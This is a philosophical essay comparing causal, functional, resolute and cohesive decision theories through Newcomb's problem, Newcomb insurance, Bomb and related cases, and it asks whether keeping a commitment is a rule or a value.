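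Schwarz also points out that which theory does better depends on which agents one compares. Among agents facing a blackmailer, those that follow CDT do better, because they pay a small sum and avoid ruin. Among agents that can see a million dollars in a transparent box, those that follow CDT leave with $1,000 more. FDT agents do better only if one also counts how often each kind of agent gets into these situations. Schwarz accepts that this wider comparison makes sense for an engineer designing an agent, but doesn't think it is the right test of a choice.

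Even in the wider comparison, FDT agents may not always do best. Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have children, which makes him miserable, while a CDT agent in his position would remain childless and happy. A commenter on the essay objects that if every father in the line had faced the same choice, the line could never have begun. Schwarz replies that he had in mind an imperfect correlation between father and son. A supporter of FDT could also say that if the father had followed CDT, the man would probably not exist to enjoy his childless life, which is again a disagreement about which agents to compare.

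Schwarz thinks an engineer could instead leave CDT alone and change what the agent wants. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, both prisoners serve five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. A prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own adds the two together. If her twin stays silent, her own silence reduces the total from ten years to two. If her twin confesses, the total is ten years whatever she does. Silence is therefore never worse than confessing and may be much better. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others, and would accept that it still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because such problems almost never arise.

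The two-boxer's most direct reply to the question about riches is that the predictor rewards a disposition, not a choice, because she fills the box before the agent chooses. On this view, the million shows that it was good to have been disposed to one-box, which Joyce's Rachel readily admits, but not that one-boxing is rational. Greene thinks that anyone who judges rationality by the effects of acts should admit that rational agents end up worse off.

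The bonus agent can answer the question of why it isn't rich by saying that it preferred something else to being rich. Greene measures success by whatever the agent ultimately values. By that measure, with a bonus of $1,000,000, the agent does better than it would by following a theory that recommended taking one box.

An agent that valued money but refused the lock could not say this. Distinguishing dispositions from choices wouldn't help it either, because before the prediction, accepting the lock is the choice with the best effects and also makes the agent the sort that the predictor rewards.

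## Whether keeping a commitment is itself a rule or a value

The opposite of an agent that turns down the lock and then takes both boxes is one that resolves, on the evening before the prediction, to take only the opaque box. The next morning it leaves the $1,000 behind and, when asked why, says that it had resolved to.

At least three explanations are possible. The agent may have been bound, so that by morning it had nothing left to decide. It may value keeping its resolutions, and have given up $1,000 for something it wanted more. Or its decision rule may evaluate whole plans instead of single acts, in which case it could want only money and still leave the $1,000.

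The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes similar remedies for people who expect to abandon their plans. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. Someone who hates breaking promises can promise a friend that she will save for retirement, which makes spending the money less attractive. The philosophers Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen think a rational agent often needs neither remedy, because adopting a plan can change what it is rational to do even when the payoffs stay the same. On their view, sticking to the plan is part of the decision rule.

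### Sophisticated and resolute choice

An agent that makes *sophisticated* choices first works out what it would do at the last decision it will face, treats that as a fact, and then decides what to do now. The money-valuing CDT agent chooses this way on the night before the prediction. It foresees that it will take both boxes whatever it resolves, so it sees no use in resolving and accepts the lock.

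A *resolute* agent keeps any plan that it was right to adopt. If it resolves to take one box, it does so without having to buy a lock to stop itself from taking both.

Gauthier and McClennen defend resoluteness by asking which way of deliberating serves an agent best. In the toxin puzzle, someone who keeps well-made plans wins the million, while someone who always chooses the act that best serves their concerns wins nothing. They conclude that a person who did well to plan on drinking the toxin is rationally required to drink it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers find this hard to believe.

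Bratman defends a less demanding version, in which a planner should consider how she will see things when the plan is over, and should usually avoid changes she will regret. His view fits a case from Warren Quinn, in which a man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each step looks worth taking, although the highest settings are agony. If he plans to stop at a low setting, he has reason to keep to that plan, because giving in every week would end in regret. The same test seems not to support drinking the toxin, because a person who had the million and had stayed well would have little to regret.

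In later work, Bratman suggests that when rationality calls for keeping to a plan against one's present preferences, there may be rational pressure to change those preferences. This makes it harder to say whether his planner acts on a rule or a value. If she follows the rule and comes to want what the plan requires, an observer would find her doing what she prefers by the time she acts.

### Constrained maximisation

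Gauthier applied similar reasoning to cooperation in *Morals by Agreement*. McClennen (2009), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, summarises the book as concluding that, under certain conditions, it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximising one's own utility. Someone with this disposition, a *constrained maximiser*, keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people who are similarly disposed. A *straightforward maximiser* breaks any agreement when she would gain by doing so.

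Suppose the twin in the twin prisoner's dilemma is replaced by a stranger, with the payoffs unchanged. The stranger is a constrained maximiser who can tell constrained from straightforward maximisers 99% of the time, and she cooperates only with people she judges to be constrained maximisers. A constrained maximiser who cooperates with her can expect $990,000, and a straightforward maximiser who defects can expect $11,000. These are also the expected payoffs of one-boxing and two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor's prediction has the same role as the stranger's judgement.

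MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* sets out the argument in two steps. The first is that it is rational to acquire the disposition, because having it brings the highest utility one can get in practice. The second is that once someone has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. A causal decision theorist can accept the first step whenever acquiring the disposition would cause others to cooperate. She will probably reject the second, as Parfit would in the case of the man who took a drug to make himself irrational.

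How we classify the agent depends on whether the second step is sound. If it is, keeping agreements is part of rational choice, and a constrained maximiser may care only about her own payoff. If it fails, she had good reason to change herself, but now she either chooses irrationally or has acquired a new value.

### Doing what one would have bound oneself to do

Resolute agents and constrained maximisers must already have a plan or a disposition to act on. Meacham proposes a rule that doesn't require either. *Cohesive decision theory* (he called it "committal" in a 2009 draft) tells an agent to do whatever it would have bound itself to do if it had been able to. It ranks comprehensive strategies by this formula:

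CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

Here ic stands for the agent's initial credences and iu for its initial utilities. The agent performs the act that the highest-ranked strategy assigns to its present situation. "Initial" might refer to the first beliefs the agent ever had, or to the beliefs it ought to have if it had no evidence. The agent still uses what it has learned, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different evidence.

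A natural objection to the cohesive rule is that people should act on the beliefs they have now. Meacham replies that this either assumes the standard theory or doesn't count against his rule, since an agent who follows the rule is acting reasonably by its standard, given the agent's current beliefs. This reply has the same weakness he found in Gibbard and Harper's answer about riches, which was consistent but would persuade only people who already agreed. His better argument is that a rule is supported by recommending the right acts, as his does in cases like Satan's Apple.

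The formula above uses the agent's initial utilities, so an agent that began life wanting only stamps and now wants only money must go on collecting stamps. That looks like loyalty to an earlier self. Meacham offers a second version that uses the agent's current utilities and its best estimate of its initial credences. Under that version the agent pursues money, so only the second version is clearly a rule for getting what the agent wants.

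Both versions can use causal or evidential probabilities, but with causal ones the recommendation can depend on the standpoint. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* points out that if the predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth, CDT recommends two-boxing from every standpoint after the birth. An agent that asks what it would have bound itself to do must therefore also decide when it would have bound itself. Son-of-CDT has the same difficulty with dates.

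Meacham developed his rule while arguing against what he calls the *Binding Principle*. According to this principle, if a theory has counterintuitive results only for agents who can't bind themselves, those results don't count against the theory. It generalizes the excuse that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne made for Eve.

The principle would help EDT more than CDT. An EDT agent who could bind herself would commit to taking one box while she still couldn't see inside either, and to betting on the Yankees while she still hadn't heard the predictor. The principle would therefore excuse EDT's most embarrassing losses. But a CDT agent whose predictor acted before she was born would still take both boxes and end up with $1,000, however good she was at binding herself.

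Meacham rejects the principle for the same reason that he rejects the excuse about Eve. He compares that excuse to the one that CDT gives strange results in cases like Death in Damascus only for agents who can't randomise. Giving the man a coin whose outcome Death can't foresee changes his decision problem, and so does giving him the power to bind himself.

If Meacham is right, a rule that evaluates plans has an advantage over CDT in these cases. An agent can have that advantage without caring about commitments for their own sake.

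### Newcomb insurance

An agent can also fail to carry out its own best plan without having any unusual values. Arif Ahmed devised a two-stage case to show this in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), and Schwarz analyses it in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*.

In the first stage, the agent faces Newcomb's problem with smaller sums. The clear box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise. The agent is almost certain that she predicted correctly. In the second stage, before anyone opens the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether she did. A bet on accuracy wins $25 or loses $75. A bet on error wins $75 or loses $25. The totals are:

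| Plan | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on accuracy | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on error | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet on accuracy | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet on error | $175 | −$25 |

A sophisticated agent first works out how it will bet. It will bet that the predictor was right, because that bet is better for anyone who thinks the chance of that is above 75%.

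The agent then evaluates its choice of boxes, taking this bet as given. If it expects to take one box, it is confident that the $100 is in the opaque box, so one-boxing is worth $125 and two-boxing $25. If it expects to take both, it is confident that the opaque box is empty, so two-boxing is worth $25 and one-boxing would lose $75. Either choice is therefore stable once the agent expects to make it.

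But both resulting plans are dominated. Whatever the predictor did, taking one box and betting on accuracy pays $50 less than taking two boxes and betting on error, and taking two boxes and betting on accuracy pays $50 less than taking one box and betting on error. Ahmed argues that this undermines the usual case for two-boxing. If it is wrong to choose an act when some identifiable alternative would certainly have been better, it should be equally wrong to make a sequence of choices with that defect, and CDT recommends such a sequence.

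Schwarz answers that the agent never controls the whole sequence. When it chooses boxes, it controls only that choice, and it should treat its later bet as if someone else were making it. Similarly, two prisoners who both confess would have done better if both had stayed silent, but neither could bring that about alone. In his view, the principle about single acts requires an agent to make the most of its present situation, which gives it no reason to worry about combinations it can't choose.

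If the agent could choose a whole plan, it would not settle on any of the four, because as soon as it expected to follow one, another would look better. *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz's follow-up to this analysis, adds an option: the agent may let a fair coin decide how many boxes it takes. The predictor foresees every choice perfectly but can't foresee the coin. The only plan the agent can now settle on is to toss the coin and bet on error, which is worth $125 if the $100 is there and $25 if it isn't, or $75 on average.

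But the agent won't carry out this plan. When it faces the choices one at a time, it can stably take one box (worth $125), take both ($25) or toss the coin ($75). Schwarz favours a version of CDT that picks the best stable option, and an agent following it takes one box, bets on accuracy and collects $125. The agent wants only dollars throughout, and it learns nothing surprising between the two stages.

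Schwarz adds that an agent that can bind its later choice should not do so here, because agents that choose one step at a time find boxes with more money in them. This would be another refusal to bind that comes from the rule rather than from a value, but it depends on his version of CDT. A more permissive version, which allows any stable option, lets the agent carry out the plan. Binding would also only be a sign that the $100 was less likely to be in the box, and would not remove it.

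Departing from the plan is profitable in that case, but it isn't always. In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow describes three boxes, A, B and C. The agent picks one and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next in the sequence, with A following C. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expected the agent to end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a bill for $100 in the one before it. Let x be the agent's credence that it will keep its first box. At the second stage, the options are worth:

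Keep: 100x − 100

Exchange: 100x − 60

Exchanging is $40 better whatever x is, so a CDT agent always pays. It ends up with an empty box and is $60 poorer, though it could have picked that box for free at the start. Schwarz replies that the agent should keep its box if the predictor can't foresee how it will settle a tie. But he concedes that it must exchange if the predictor can, and calls the case worrying.

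An agent that kept its first box would save the $60. It might keep the box because it is resolute, or because it follows CDT and values sticking to its choices at more than $40.

### Commitment theory

Elias Schmied proposes removing loyalty to one's plans from decision theory. He wrote his essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* for readers of LessWrong, an online forum where FDT and related theories have many supporters. He starts from an ordinary case of blackmail, where everyone agrees it would be good to have committed not to pay. He then suggests making one general commitment now, to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing.

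Someone who has made this "great commitment" pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. She may think that paying is irrational, but she can't imagine doing anything else. Schmied says that decision theory is about which choices are rational, while commitment theory is about how to make one's future self choose irrationally when that would help. He describes the commitment as a psychological change that gives a person a new sense of acting correctly, similar to loyalty to her past self. He says it leads to the same acts as FDT without any strange claims about influencing the past. He also thinks the cut-off that is a problem for Son-of-CDT needn't worry people, since nobody has predicted their earlier selves accurately enough for it to matter.

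This makes loyalty sound like a value. If it is one, a person who has made the great commitment can still follow CDT, like the one-boxer who cares about leaving the clear box behind. But loyalty of ordinary strength won't match FDT's recommendations in every case, because a large enough loss will outweigh it. To match them all, it would have to override everything else the person wants, and it would then behave much more like a rule. Schmied says people can already do this sort of thing, as when they resolve to get up early and then do. That shows that resolutions can overcome some reluctance, but getting up early requires only a small sacrifice.

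Wei Dai, who did early work on the family of theories that includes FDT, objects in the comments that the proposal gives up the word "rational". He thinks the meaning of that word matters more than making particular recommendations easier to accept. Until someone has ruled out a simpler account, that people should just do what is rational at all times, he doesn't want to say that they should force their future selves to be irrational.

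Schmied replies that rationality could have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. Wei Dai worries that this framing would win converts but cause more confusion later. Schmied says in a note that he thinks it ultimately fails, because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions, and that he recommends it mainly as a way to start a conversation.

Their disagreement is partly about persuasion, but Wei Dai's objection also bears on how to classify the agent. If loyalty lies outside rational choice, the person who pays the driver does so because her character keeps her from choosing well. FDT's supporters, however, think she chose correctly.

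### When the agent can see what keeping faith will cost

Since all of these agents leave the $1,000 in the ordinary Newcomb problem, other cases have to distinguish them. The following agents and the arithmetic about them are invented:

- The *bound agent* follows CDT and values only money, but has accepted a lock.
- The *faithful agent* follows CDT and values keeping a resolution at $5,000.
- The *resolute agent* values only money and keeps any resolution that it did well to make.
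- The *cohesive agent* values only money and does what it would have bound itself to do before the prediction.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Meacham takes from Gibbard and Harper, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. Suppose the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if she expects the agent to take only that box when it sees the money inside. The agent arrives and sees $1,000,000 in the large box and $1,000 in the other.

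All four agents leave the $1,000. The bound agent has no choice. The faithful agent gives up $1,000 for something worth $5,000 to it. Seeing the million doesn't change this comparison, because under CDT taking the second box was always worth exactly $1,000 more. The resolute and cohesive agents get nothing they want in return at that moment, and they can admit that they would be $1,000 richer if they took the money.

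Now suppose that the small box holds $10,000 and everyone knows this from the start. The faithful agent would take both boxes, because it values its loyalty at only $5,000. It knows this the night before, so it can't sincerely resolve to leave the small box, and it needs a lock. The resolute and cohesive agents would still leave the small box. With a 99% reliable predictor, they would do so for any amount up to about $989,900, above which the plan is no longer worth making. If the predictor were only 60% reliable, the limit would be about $333,000. The faithful agent's limit is $5,000 in both cases.

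The agents also differ when they have made no resolution, as when they first hear of the problem while looking into the boxes. The faithful agent has no commitment to keep, so it takes both boxes, and so does the resolute agent. The cohesive agent leaves the $1,000, because it would have bound itself to do so if it had thought of it.

A careless resolution has the opposite effect. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the large box is filled, and the agent has resolved to leave the small one only because it didn't read the rules. The faithful agent keeps its resolution and gives up $1,000. The resolute and cohesive agents take both boxes, because leaving the small one was never a plan worth adopting.

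The agent stands to lose much more in Bomb, a case from the philosopher William MacAskill. In Schmied's version, the agent can see the bomb in the left-hand box instead of reading about it in a note. The right-hand box holds a glitter bomb, so going right means hours of cleaning. The predictor is as reliable as before, and the agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will reward it for its choice.

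Suppose the cleaning is as bad as losing $100 and burning to death is as bad as losing $1 billion. Before the prediction, planning to go right costs $100, while planning to go left has an expected cost of far less than a cent. The cohesive agent therefore goes left and burns. The resolute agent does the same if it had planned to go left. The bound agent also burns if it accepted a device that would push it left, though it makes no decision in front of the bomb.

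The faithful agent goes right and cleans up the glitter. It would go left only if it valued its loyalty at almost $1 billion. It isn't surprised to see the bomb, because a good predictor would expect it to save itself. The cohesive agent should be astonished to see the bomb, because the predictor almost never makes that error.

Schmied writes a monologue for a person who has made the great commitment and sees the bomb. The speaker first asks what her past self would have committed to, as the cohesive agent would. She then reaches for the right-hand box and finds that she can't take it, as though she were bound. Finally, she reflects that she would hate herself for betraying her past self, which is the faithful agent's reason. The monologue is easier to sympathise with than a bare calculation, but much of its plausibility comes from moving between explanations that recommend different acts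 when the stakes change.

| Case | Bound agent | Faithful agent | Resolute agent | Cohesive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Million visible, $1,000 in the small box | Leaves the $1,000 | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Million visible, $10,000 in the small box | Leaves the $10,000 | Takes it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| No lock or resolution beforehand | Takes the $1,000 | Takes it | Takes it | Leaves it |
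| Careless lock or resolution, coin toss fills the large box | Leaves the $1,000 | Leaves it | Takes it | Takes it |
| Bomb visible, after a lock or plan to go left | Burns | Goes right | Burns | Burns |

### One standard for both agents

A causal decision theorist and a supporter of cohesive decision theory can each attribute the other's choice to an extra value, because each assumes that everyone follows the same rule she does. The causal decision theorist may say that the agent that takes both boxes is simply being rational, while the agent that keeps its resolution must value fidelity, since by CDT's calculation only some extra value could make it worth leaving $1,000 behind. The supporter of cohesive decision theory can say that the two-boxer must love taking the $1,000, since by her calculation nothing else could make it worth being the sort of agent that finds an empty box.

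A fairer standard asks what the consideration does when the agent compares its options. A value is one of the things that the agent is comparing. It has a price, and the agent gives it up when something else is worth more. A rule determines how the agent makes the comparison, for instance whether it ranks acts or plans and which probabilities it uses. If we apply this to both agents, the pull of the local gain can be either a value or part of a rule, and so can keeping faith:

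| | Taking the local gain | Keeping faith with a plan |
|---|---|---|
| As a value | Bonus agent | Faithful agent |
| As part of the rule | Money-valuing CDT agent | Cohesive agent |

Like the bonus agent, the faithful agent refuses a free lock offered before the prediction. With the lock on, it can expect $990,000. Without the lock, it will take one box by its own choice, the predictor will probably foresee this, and it will also have the satisfaction of keeping its resolution, so declining is worth $995,000. The faithful agent needs only a mild attachment to refuse, because keeping faith makes the million likely, whereas the bonus agent's attachment makes it unlikely and so has to be worth more than $979,000.

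The standard can't classify every agent. Someone with an absolute constraint against breaking well-made resolutions, and no other unusual values, does whatever the resolute agent does. The same difficulty arose in comparing an agent that has a constraint against arranging to forgo gains with one that never considers doing so. Bratman's later view raises a different problem for the standard, because his planner's rule works by changing what she prefers.

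A rule that evaluates plans fully explains why an agent that wants only money would leave $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem. CDT fully explains why such an agent would take the $1,000, but not why it would refuse the lock the night before.
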